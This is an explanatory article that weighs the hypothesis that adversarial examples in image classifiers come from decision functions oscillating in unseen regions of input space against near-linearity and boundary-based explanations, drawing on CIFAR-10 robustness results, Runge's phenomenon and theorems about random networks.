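# Whether an oscillating decision function in unseen regions of input space explains adversarial examples

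## Classifiers, input space and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, although the classifier labelled the original correctly. In the most studied case, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks, the classifiers behind most modern image recognition, make such errors, but they still disagree about why. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) mentions three of the proposed causes: that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, that they rely on patterns which a small change can overturn, and that they generalise poorly to inputs unlike their training data.

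According to another proposal, the oscillation hypothesis, training determines a classifier's output only near the training data, and elsewhere the output switches back and forth between classes over short distances, so a wrong answer is always close by. Evaluating this hypothesis requires some understanding of the input space and how to measure distances in it.

### Images as points

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train networks on 50,000 of them and test them on the other 10,000. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. By convention, each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

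A list of two such numbers marks a point in a square, a list of three marks a point in a cube, and a list of 3,072 marks a point in a cube with D = 3,072 dimensions. Distance and direction work in this cube much as they do in three dimensions. This cube is the input space, and every possible colour image of that size is a point in it. Image files store each brightness as one of 256 levels, so there are 256 to the power 3,072 different images, a number about 7,400 digits long. Nearly all of them look like television static. The support of the data distribution is the part of the space where the distribution has probability, which here is roughly the photographs that might have ended up in CIFAR-10.

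A classifier takes a point x, computes ten scores, one per class, and labels x with the class that has the highest score. The function from points to scores is called the decision function. It divides the cube into class regions, such as the set of all points the network labels "cat". Two regions meet at a boundary, where the two highest scores tie. People label images too, and a person's cat region need not match the network's. An adversarial example is a point where the network and a person disagree, very close to a point where they agree.

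Training determines the network's regions. A network computes its scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. The weights start out random. For each training image, the training program converts the scores into probabilities and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network did. The loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The program then uses calculus to find the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times.

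This procedure evaluates the decision function only at the training images, or at slightly shifted and mirrored copies of them. Its values everywhere else are a by-product of fitting those images. An unseen region is a part of the input space that holds no training data. With 50,000 training points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the space is unseen, including the immediate surroundings of each training photograph. The function can still be accurate at unseen points, since the test photographs are unseen too and an ordinary network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, labels 94.78% of them correctly.

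### The size of a change

A change to an image is also a list of 3,072 numbers, δ, each of which is added to one brightness value. Two measures of its size are common in the literature.

The L2 size is ordinary straight-line length, found by squaring all the entries, adding them up and taking the square root. The L-infinity size is the largest entry, ignoring sign. A limit on L-infinity size therefore restricts how much each value can change, but not how many values can change.

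The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity size of 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness. That is about 0.031. If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74,

and no change within the limit can be longer. The diagonal of the cube, from the all-black image to the all-white one, has length 55.4, so 1.74 is about 3% of the way across.

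Turning a single pixel from black to white, by comparison, changes three values by 1 each, which gives an L2 length of √3, or about 1.73. So a faint shift of the whole picture and one glaring dot are practically the same size in L2, though the dot is about 32 times larger in L-infinity. Neither measure closely tracks what people notice, but researchers use them because they are simple to state and compute. The other common test on CIFAR-10 limits the L2 length to 0.5, or a little over two brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares defended networks with ordinary ones, describes this as a weaker threat than 8/255 in L-infinity.

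### How a search finds a harmful change

The gradient that drives training also serves to break the result. In training, the image stays fixed and the program asks how the loss responds to each weight. An attacker fixes the weights and asks how the loss responds to each of the 3,072 brightness values. Call those slopes g₁ to g₃₀₇₂. For a small enough change, the loss rises by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₃₀₇₂δ₃₀₇₂.

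If no entry of δ may exceed some limit ε in size, this sum is greatest when every value moves by exactly ε, upward where its slope is positive and downward where it is negative. A single step like this is often enough. Because the slopes change as the image moves, a stronger attack takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this attack during training. It starts from a random change within a limit of 8/255 and takes ten steps of 2/255, trimming any entry that exceeds the limit after each step.

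The discovery came from a slightly different search. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had expected a good image classifier to be stable under small changes, since a tiny change to a picture does not alter what the picture shows. To check, they took an image x and a wrong label, and looked for the change r of smallest L2 length that would make the network give x + r that label, while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network. They settled for an approximation, minimising the sum

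c × (size of r) + (loss of x + r, measured against the wrong label)

with a standard gradient-based optimiser, and varying the weight c to find a small r that still produced the wrong label. They ran the search on small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on AlexNet, then a leading network for large photographs, and on a car detector built from a network that had learned from about ten million YouTube images. It worked on all of them. The AlexNet pictures that they published look unchanged to a person, and AlexNet labels every one of the altered copies "ostrich". It was Szegedy and colleagues who named such inputs adversarial examples.

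### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The most studied defence is to train on the attacks themselves. In adversarial training, the program first searches for a harmful change to each training image and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. As a formula, it looks for weights θ that minimise the average over the training data of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), the maximum running over every δ with L-infinity size at most 8/255,

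where f_θ is the network, y the correct label and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. No one can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large network, so a few gradient steps stand in for it. With ten steps per image, Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of a training iteration at nine times the normal cost. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried mixing adversarial examples into the training of a digit classifier in 2013, though what they hoped to improve was its accuracy on ordinary digits.

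The measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every tested change up to a set size. A network that classifies a photograph correctly under four attacks may misclassify it under a fifth, so a published figure can only go down as attacks improve. RobustBench therefore runs AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, on every network it lists, and also records any lower figure from a more tailored attack.

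As of April 2026, the highest accuracy under attack to have held up on that leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network that achieved it on 300 million synthetic images, and it labels 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly. With an add-on called MeanSparse, the same network scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an attack fitted to the add-on's design cut this to 73.10%. The 2018 network that made multi-step adversarial training standard scores 44.04%, so there has been real progress, but Bunzel finds that the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks in this category are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

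One higher number has appeared since. In September 2026 Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reported 76.63% for a network that had never trained on adversarial examples. It starts each computation from a random internal state, which calls for a different version of AutoAttack, and they do not treat the result as directly comparable with the leaderboard's. RobustBench excludes randomised defences because they often make gradients harder to follow without making the network much more robust. (The "oscillatory" units in this network are internal states that rotate and pull on one another. They have nothing to do with a label that oscillates across input space.)

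### Four facts that an explanation must meet

The changes that fool ordinary networks can be tiny. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues measured an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The 8/255 limit allows larger changes, and on images as small as CIFAR-10's these sometimes alter what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers images that AutoAttack had altered to defeat their best network, and estimated that about one in ten no longer fitted its original label. The robust accuracy of the best defended networks therefore falls short of 100% partly because some altered images no longer match their labels. This does not account for the errors of ordinary networks, which fail on far smaller changes.

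Almost every input has an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues report finding them for every network and sample they tried, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly has a robust accuracy of 0.0% against perturbations of up to 8/255. An explanation must therefore account for more than occasional weak spots. It must also cover more than deep networks. Three of the MNIST classifiers in the 2013 experiments had no hidden layers, so their scores were linear functions of the pixels, and the search succeeded on those as well. Along a straight line, a linear classifier's label can never leave a class and return to it, so oscillation cannot be the cause for these three, although they were crude classifiers that made errors on 7% to 20% of unaltered test digits.

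Random changes of the same size rarely cause errors. On two of the digit networks, random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, while deliberately chosen changes of around 0.06 caused every image to be misclassified. It is odd that every image has a misclassified input nearby, yet a random change almost never produces one. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy small "pockets" of low probability, an idea close to the oscillation hypothesis.

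Many of the changes also fool other networks, including some with a different number of layers and some trained on an entirely separate set of images, though the changes are much less effective on the latter. If the errors came only from accidents in how one network filled in the space between its training points, there would be little reason to expect a second network to make the same ones.

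## What the oscillation hypothesis claims

The oscillation hypothesis has no founding paper. It is a family of claims that various people have made since 2013, often in a sentence or two, and some versions assert much more than others. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Training constrains the decision function only near the training data.
2. Elsewhere, the network's label changes back and forth over short distances.
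3. Regions where this happens come within a tiny step of ordinary images.
4. A short step from an ordinary image therefore reaches a wrong label.

The fourth line has been observed in ordinary networks and is undisputed. Researchers disagree about whether the first three lines are true and whether they explain the fourth.

### What each premise needs

Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training images equally well. But the hypothesis also needs training to leave the network's outputs on other inputs undetermined, and they are more constrained than one might expect. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) took three CIFAR-10 training images at a time, spread 2,500 points over the plane through them, and compared the labels that separately trained networks gave to those points. Nearly all of the points are blended photographs that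 no network had seen. Across 500 such planes, standard ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different random starting weights agreed on about 84% of the points. So if training stops constraining the outputs a short distance from a photograph, it must do so only in some directions, while still constraining them much farther away in others.

A lack of constraint does not produce oscillation by itself, since an unconstrained function could just as well be flat. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) found in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* that untrained networks, which no data constrain, break the input space into very few regions. Somepalli and colleagues also plotted planes through images with shuffled pixels, which are far from any photograph, and saw large, smooth, uniform regions. The hypothesis therefore needs a mechanism by which fitting the data creates oscillation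 near the data.

"Short distances" also needs a number. If the label changes every ℓ units along a line, every point on the line is within ℓ/2 of a change. The usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so ℓ can be at most 1 if every point is to have a change within that limit. The label must then change at least once per unit of length, in a cube whose diagonal is 55.4.

The oscillating regions must come close to practically every photograph, because ordinary networks have a robust accuracy of around zero. But any oscillation at the scale of adversarial changes must be limited to a small share of the possible directions. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise of size 0.3, about five times the size of their adversarial changes, to training digits, two of their networks misclassified only 5.0% and 4.3% of the digits. If the label had alternated in every direction at the scale of the adversarial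 changes, most of the noisy digits would have been misclassified.

The hypothesis also has difficulty explaining why a single gradient step often produces an adversarial example. The gradient at the original photograph is a poor guide to the function's value once the function has reversed direction, so a step that spanned several oscillations would end on a more or less arbitrary label. A defender could reply that the function crosses the decision boundary before it first reverses. That may well be true, but then the first crossing explains the error without the later oscillations.

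### Measuring oscillation

Let x be a correctly classified image and u a direction of length 1. Let g(t) be the score of the correct class at x + tu minus the highest score of any other class there. The predicted label is correct while g(t) is positive and becomes wrong where g(t) drops below zero.

The most direct measure of oscillation is the number of label changes per unit length, but with ten classes some changes are not oscillation. A linear classifier never returns to a label it has left, yet it can pass through all ten labels along a line, with nine changes. Oscillation requires a return to an earlier label. The wavelength is the length of one full cycle, out of a label and back into it. If g(t) = A sin(2πt/λ), the wavelength is λ and the label changes 2/λ times per unit length.

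A third measure is energy at high frequency. Fourier analysis writes g over a segment as a sum of sine waves, and this measure is the share of the total squared amplitude in waves shorter than some cutoff. It can mislead because small ripples on a large positive g raise it without changing the label, and a single abrupt drop in g also raises it. It is also different from frequency inside the picture, which is how fine-grained the pattern of altered pixels is. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) studied that other kind in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* and found that whether adversarial changes are fine-grained or coarse depends on the dataset.

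Somepalli and colleagues compute a fragmentation score in two dimensions by counting the connected single-label regions in the plane through three images and averaging the count over 1,000 planes. The score misses oscillation finer than the spacing of their sampling grid. Two photographs whose brightness values typically differ by 0.25 lie about 55.4 × 0.25 ≈ 14 apart, so with roughly fifty points to a side, neighbouring points are about 0.3 apart, which is more than half of the 0.5 limit.

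Oscillation and steepness are different properties, though people often confuse them. Multiplying all ten scores by 100 makes the function 100 times steeper but changes no label anywhere. A steep slope can, however, bring a boundary close. If the correct class leads by 2 and the lead shrinks by 10 per unit length, it reaches zero after 0.2. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, a 2021 paper, bases its explanation on this effect. In that model, a single boundary undulates gently around the training images, and the scores change steeply at right angles to the surface on which the images lie. The steepness makes training easier, because the boundary has to bend only slightly around each image, but it also puts a wrong label very close by. The model involves no oscillation. Oscillation with a short wavelength does require a steep slope unless the swings are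 tiny, because the sine wave above reaches a slope of 2πA/λ.

Curvature is also different from oscillation. Along a straight line through a ball-shaped region, the label changes twice and returns to its original value, even though the ball has one smooth boundary. Two label changes are therefore weak evidence of oscillation. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists curved boundaries as a separate explanation, along with "boundary tilting", in which a boundary runs close to the data at a slant.

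### Runge's example

Much of the hypothesis's appeal comes from a picture in one dimension. Take the function 1/(1 + 25x²), a smooth bump with height 1 at x = 0 that falls to 0.038 at x = ±1. Mark eleven equally spaced points on it, at −1, −0.8, and so on up to 1. Exactly one polynomial of degree 10 or less passes through all eleven. Halfway between the points it takes these values (the negative side mirrors them):

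| x | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function | 0.800 | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.075 | 0.047 |
| Polynomial | 0.843 | 0.235 | 0.254 | −0.226 | 1.579 |

We can turn this into a classifier by labeling a point A if the value is above 0.15 and B otherwise. Between 0 and 1, the true label changes once, from A to B at about 0.48. The polynomial gives the true label at every marked point but changes label three times: to B between 0.5 and 0.6, back to A just after 0.8, and to B again before 1. Its value at x = 0.81 is 0.162, so a step of 0.01 from the marked point at 0.8 gives a wrong label. All four lines of the argument hold in this example.

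Adding more equally spaced points makes the swings larger. With 21 points, the polynomial takes the value −39.95 at x = 0.95, where the function is 0.042. Maes (2007) notes in *Runge's Phenomenon* that the error grows without bound as the number of equally spaced points increases, but shrinks with Chebyshev points, which are denser near the two ends. With eleven Chebyshev points, the polynomial is never off by more than 0.11, even though the gaps in the middle are 0.28 wide, compared with 0.2 for equal spacing. The swings therefore come from fitting a polynomial through equally spaced points, since wide gaps alone are not enough to cause them.

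The example need not carry over to trained networks, mainly because the polynomial has eleven coefficients for eleven points, so only one set of coefficients fits. A network with just enough capacity to fit its training set is in a similar position, which researchers call the interpolation threshold. A much larger network can fit the same data with many different functions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, explains that training may then select a smoother one, or one with smaller weights.

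Somepalli and colleagues tested this by training versions of ResNet-18 that differed in width, the number of pattern detectors per layer. They gave 20% of the training images wrong labels to make the effect easier to see. Fragmentation peaked sharply near width 10, where the network could only just fit the data, and had fallen again by width 20 (the standard width is 64). With clean labels, the peak was slight and came near width 7. The wide networks fitted almost all the wrong labels with fewer regions, so the extra regions at the peak were oscillations that weren't needed to fit the data. Mouton and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in smaller networks with 10% wrong labels, though they say the cause remains unknown. The 2022 paper *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* reports a similar curve for how sharply the loss changes around training points, even in networks trained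 only on random labels.

Something like Runge's swings does occur in neural networks, but mainly in those with widths near the peak. The full-width networks that people use are past the peak, and attacks still succeed against them almost every time. This counts against the hypothesis, but not decisively, because a plane through three photographs is unlikely to contain the direction of an attack, and the grid is coarse.

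### Pockets, gaps and squiggles

The earliest precursor of the hypothesis is the pocket conjecture of Szegedy and colleagues. They suggested that the inputs that fool a network may be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet dense "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies near virtually every test image. They added that they did not understand how often such inputs occur.

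The comparison with the rational numbers is partly apt, because there are rationals as close as you like to any point on the number line, yet a point drawn at random is almost certainly irrational. It cannot be literally true of a network, though, because the scores vary continuously. If a wrong class has strictly the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point. Wrong regions therefore have volume, whereas the rationals have zero total length. A workable version of the claim is that wrong regions hold very little total probability, but nearly every image has one close by. This is also weaker than oscillation, because a line through a single wrong region changes label only twice, on entering and leaving, and oscillation would need many such regions in a row.

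Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with a "high non-linearity hypothesis", which holds that the strong non-linearity of deep networks creates the pockets that contain adversarial examples. They also say that no explanation of adversarial examples is generally accepted.

The claim that training leaves gaps appears in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides for a November 2014 reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, posted in 2019. Training rewards a network for its performance on a finite set of images, about ten million in the largest experiment discussed, and there are big gaps around every one of them. The training objective doesn't require continuity on a small scale, so on this view a network that fails in the gaps is still doing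 what it was designed to do. Martin Azizyan, an audience member, pointed out that a classifier could even be wrong on a dense set of inputs without any effect on its average error. The speaker agreed but suggested that it would be hard to prove such a set of "adversarial dogs" exists. The argument implies only that training would not stop the function from oscillating in the gaps, not that it does oscillate there.

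Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gave an informal version of the hypothesis in 2018. In a comment quoted in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, he expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learns, and took adversarial examples as a sign that current networks have them. The essay leans towards other explanations.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested how isolated the pockets are. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear one and a small deep network for MNIST digits, and OverFeat, a large network for photographs. They added random noise to each image, 100 times at each of a range of strengths, and recorded the label. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial change to push the images completely out of the wrong region, especially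 for OverFeat. The regions around the original images were even more stable. Serban and colleagues cite a study by Gu and Rigazio that also found the pockets to be fairly large and continuous.

These results rule out tiny, scattered points of misclassification, but they are weaker evidence against thin layers. OverFeat's inputs have 146,523 values, and random noise is spread over all these dimensions. Noise of the same length as the adversarial change typically moves the image along any chosen direction by only about 1/√146,523, or 1/383, of that length. A misclassified region could therefore be quite thin in one direction, and an image inside it could still keep its wrong label under random noise, just as a photograph keeps its correct label when a boundary is close by.

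### What oscillation predicts

If every image has a wrong label close to it, the cause could be oscillation or a single nearby boundary. To tell them apart, researchers have to look past the first boundary crossing. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song make a related criticism of earlier work, which examined only small balls around images or a few dimensions. They argue for examining more directions and greater distances.

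If the function oscillates, continuing in the same direction after an attack succeeds should soon restore the correct label, then change it again, repeatedly and at a roughly steady rate. With a single boundary, the label stays wrong for a long stretch or changes to a third class without returning to the correct one. A curved boundary can also restore the correct label once, so the hypothesis has to predict many returns.

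The oscillation hypothesis also predicts wrong labels in many unrelated directions around an image. A single flat boundary can produce wrong labels in several directions too, but their number is limited. If the boundary is at distance d, a step of length ε crosses it only if the cosine of the angle between the step and the shortest route to the boundary is at least d/ε. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/d)² such directions can cross the boundary. With a boundary at distance 0.1 and steps of length 0.5, the limit is 25 directions in a 3,072-dimensional input space. If there are nine other classes, each with its own flat boundary at that distance, the limit rises to 225. Finding a few dozen wrong directions would therefore be little evidence of oscillation. Finding many more than 225 would rule out flat boundaries at that distance, but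 strongly curved ones would remain possible.

The third prediction is that each network should make its own errors, since accidents such as the random starting weights would decide what fills the gaps. Somepalli and colleagues found this pattern where they did measure strong fragmentation, near width 10. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed about the regions there far more than wide networks did. Adversarial examples, however, often fool several networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who blame near-linear behaviour instead, ask why several extremely non-linear models would all label points outside the data in the same way. The hypothesis could account for this if the same data or a similar network design produced the same oscillation in each network. But then either the data would not leave the function free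 in the gaps, or the explanation would lie in whatever the designs have in common.

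## Whether trained networks oscillate or behave almost linearly

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the best-known rival to the oscillation hypothesis, and it is close to the opposite. They argued that networks misclassify adversarial examples because their scores change too steadily, so that many tiny changes to an image, all pushing a score the same way, add up to a large change in the score. Their argument has a mathematical part, that a linear function is enough to produce adversarial examples, and an empirical part, that trained networks are close to linear over the distances that matter. The mathematical part holds, with a qualification about the weights. The measurements don't support strict linearity, but most of them also count against the idea that the label keeps switching back and forth.

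### Many small changes that add up

Suppose that a class score is a weighted sum of the brightness values, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂, or w·x for short. If each value can change by at most ε, the score rises most when every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The rise is then

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|).

If the weights come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, their average size is √(2/π) × s ≈ 0.798s, so this aligned change moves the score by about 3,072 × 0.798 × εs ≈ 2,451εs. If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only √3,072 × εs ≈ 55.4εs. Both changes have the same L2 and L-infinity sizes, but the aligned one has about 44 times the effect. For D input values, the ratio is about 0.8√D, which gives 22 for a 784-pixel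 MNIST digit and about 310 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

The aligned change alters the label only if it is large enough to cancel the photograph's original score. If brightness is measured from mid-grey and a photograph's values typically lie 0.25 away from it, the photograph has length 55.4 × 0.25 ≈ 13.9, and random weights give it a score of about 13.9s, positive or negative. An aligned change cancels that score when ε = 13.9/2,451 ≈ 0.0057, or about one and a half of the 255 brightness steps. Random signs at the same ε shift the score by about a fortieth of its value. So a linear function, which cannot oscillate, accounts for two puzzling facts about adversarial examples: the harmful changes are tiny, and random changes of the same size are almost harmless.

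The qualification is that trained weights are not random. Training tends to line them up with the differences between classes, and then the original score is also a sum of many small contributions that agree, and it can also grow in proportion to D. If an image lies on the correct side of the boundary by an amount a in every pixel, no change smaller than a per pixel can move it across. Linearity thus makes small attacks possible without guaranteeing them. Tanay and Griffin (2016) likewise found the formal argument unconvincing. They showed that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples, and that those of other linear classifiers differ from the ones that affect deep networks. (Their own explanation is boundary tilting.)

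Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with a single gradient step, an attack now called the fast gradient sign method. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of them when every pixel moved by 0.25 in the worst direction. The same step size caused errors on 89.4% of MNIST test digits for a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, though people can still read the digits. The attack extrapolates from one gradient along a straight line, so its success suggests that a linear approximation of the function is useful over that step. The approximation doesn't have to be accurate, because the attack works whenever the correct class no longer has the highest score at the end of the step, even if the function is not linear along the way.

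A comparison with a less linear model supports the same conclusion. Each unit in a radial basis function network responds only to inputs near a stored pattern. Under the same attack, such a network without hidden layers misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network.

The most direct evidence comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who moved an image of a 4 forwards and backwards along the attack direction and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and once the label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of step sizes. An oscillating label would have returned to 4 repeatedly. They concluded that adversarial examples occupy broad continuous regions rather than "fine pockets". However, the plot covers only one digit, one network and one direction, so it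 doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

### Networks with random weights

For networks whose weights are still random, near-linearity is a theorem. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

f(x) = (1/√k) × [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)],

where k is the number of hidden units, ψ is the nonlinear operation, each a is +1 or −1 at random, and each w is a list of d Gaussian weights with variance 1/d. The sign of f is the label, and the input x has length √d. With high probability, f(x) is no larger than a constant and the gradient is at least as long as another constant. The key step is to show that the gradient hardly changes anywhere within a distance of x that is much smaller than √d. Inside that ball f is therefore almost linear, and a walk of constant length along the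 gradient is enough to reverse its sign. Relative to the input, the walk is tiny, about 1/√d of its length.

The reason is easiest to see when ψ is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The gradient is then a sum over the active units, those with positive w·x, so it changes only when a unit switches on or off. A unit switches if the plane w·x = 0 passes between the old and new inputs. For random weights, the probability of this is the angle between the inputs divided by π. With d = 3,072 and a sideways step of length 1, the angle is about 1/√3,072 = 0.018 radians, so only about 0.6% of the units switch. Most of the proof shows that an attacker who knows the weights cannot find a direction in which the gradient changes much more than this.

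For a photograph of length 13.9, 1/√d of the length is 0.25, half the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theorem multiplies it by an unspecified constant. The ReLU version also requires k to be larger than about d(log d)² but smaller than an exponential in a power of d. Bubeck and colleagues say that the function might be very complicated outside the ball, at distances comparable to √d.

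Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. For an input x and a failure probability p, a change along the gradient of length at most

c × √(log(1/p)/d) × (length of x)

reverses the sign with probability at least 1 − p. The constant c grows exponentially with the number of layers. The proof again shows that the gradient is nearly constant in a large ball. It needs the narrowest layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest, and the exponent in the proof is 240 per hidden layer, which puts the condition far beyond any real network. They also proved that if the depth grows fast enough with d, the network computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples. So random ReLU networks come out nearly linear at fixed depth and nearly flat at great depth,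 and neither kind oscillates over short distances.

The conditions in the proofs are probably much stricter than necessary. Bubeck and colleagues generated 100 random networks and tried 100 inputs on each. Once d and k exceeded about 50, a gradient step reversed the sign of the output in every case, and the average step needed stayed roughly the same as d and k grew further. They saw the same pattern in networks with up to six hidden layers, though these needed larger values of d and k.

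Both theorems limit the width of the layers. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed this limit and allowed almost any nonlinear operation whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. They proved that the attack succeeds with probability approaching 1 as the dimension and width increase, while the change becomes vanishingly small relative to the input. In exchange for this generality, they proved less about the shape of the function. They showed that it is almost linear along the gradient, the direction in which the attack moves, but left open how it behaves in other directions.

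The theorems apply only to networks before training, when their labels mean nothing. They fit the finding by Mouton and colleagues that untrained networks divide the input space into very few regions. The oscillation hypothesis, however, is about how fitting the data changes the function. Bartlett and colleagues list it as an open question whether networks remain nearly linear after training. Montanari and Wu mention a result that two-layer ReLU networks trained to fit their data perfectly are also vulnerable, provided that there are no more than √d training examples. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55, but the training set has 50,000 examples.

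### Bends along the way to an adversarial example

A ReLU network is piecewise linear and changes slope wherever a unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm to find every such change along a line through the input space. They applied it to trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, following the line from a test image to its single-step adversarial counterpart. The line crossed many linear pieces, so the networks were not strictly linear between the two images. It also crossed more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 for ordinary networks on one of the two datasets.

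Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

That is a strong objection to the claim that networks are linear around each image, but weaker evidence for oscillation. The label along the line depends on the slope in the direction of travel, and the gradient can change in 3,071 other dimensions. Suppose the gradient changes by 2.5 times its own length, in a direction unrelated to the attack. Only about 1/55.4 of that change, or 0.045 of the gradient's original length, falls along the line. The slope along a sign-aligned attack starts at about 0.8 of that length, so it would change by roughly 6%. Real changes in the gradient may be related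 to the attack, so this shows only that a large difference between gradients is compatible with a score that falls steadily along the line.

Some evidence suggests that extrapolation works at this range. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compared the distance to the boundary in the direction given by a linear approximation with the distance to the closest boundary point in any direction. The linear approximation often gave an accurate estimate, which would be hard to explain if the network's score reversed several times before the boundary.

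The number of linear pieces also doesn't determine how often the predicted label changes. A score can change slope a thousand times while decreasing and cross zero only once. Conversely, *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) searched the linear pieces around 1,000 test images and found that a single piece may contain several class regions.

One result from Sotoudeh and Thakur fits the oscillation hypothesis. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones over the same distance. If networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, one might expect the resistant ones to have more pieces. A defender of the linear explanation can answer that vulnerability depends on the slope, since a linear function that is almost flat is hard to attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces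 makes a network robust, robustness training removes pieces as a side effect, or something else causes both.

### The size and shape of class regions

If training left class regions in scattered fragments, a path between two correctly classified photographs of the same class would often have to leave the region. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* examined the straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in a test set, and 89% of them stayed entirely in the region that the network labels "ship". Brightness values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated photographs are typically about √2 × 0.25 × 55.4 ≈ 20 apart. The hypothesis needs the label to change at least once per unit of length, or about 20 times over that distance. The other 11% of the lines left the region, but every pair of ships was connected by some path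 inside it, if necessary through other ships.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, ran a broader test on CaffeNet, a network for large photographs. Their program looks for a path between two images with the same label that stays inside that label's region. It tries a straight line first. If the line leaves the region, the program moves the midpoint to the nearest point with the right label and repeats the process on each half, until every sampled point on the path has that label. They tested 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs. In the second, one was an adversarial example, a photograph of something else altered to receive the other image's label. In the third, one was a random image altered in the same way. The program found a path for every pair, and the paths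 were close to straight.

The result for adversarial examples counts against the pocket conjecture, because it means that an image the network mistakes for a puma lies in the same connected region as images of real pumas. It doesn't settle the matter, because two connected regions can still alternate many times along a straight line, as two interlocked combs do along a line drawn across their teeth. Fawzi and colleagues also found that the regions have complicated shapes. A random blend of two images from the same region stayed in it about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually did not. They show one straight line between two photographs that crosses four other class regions.

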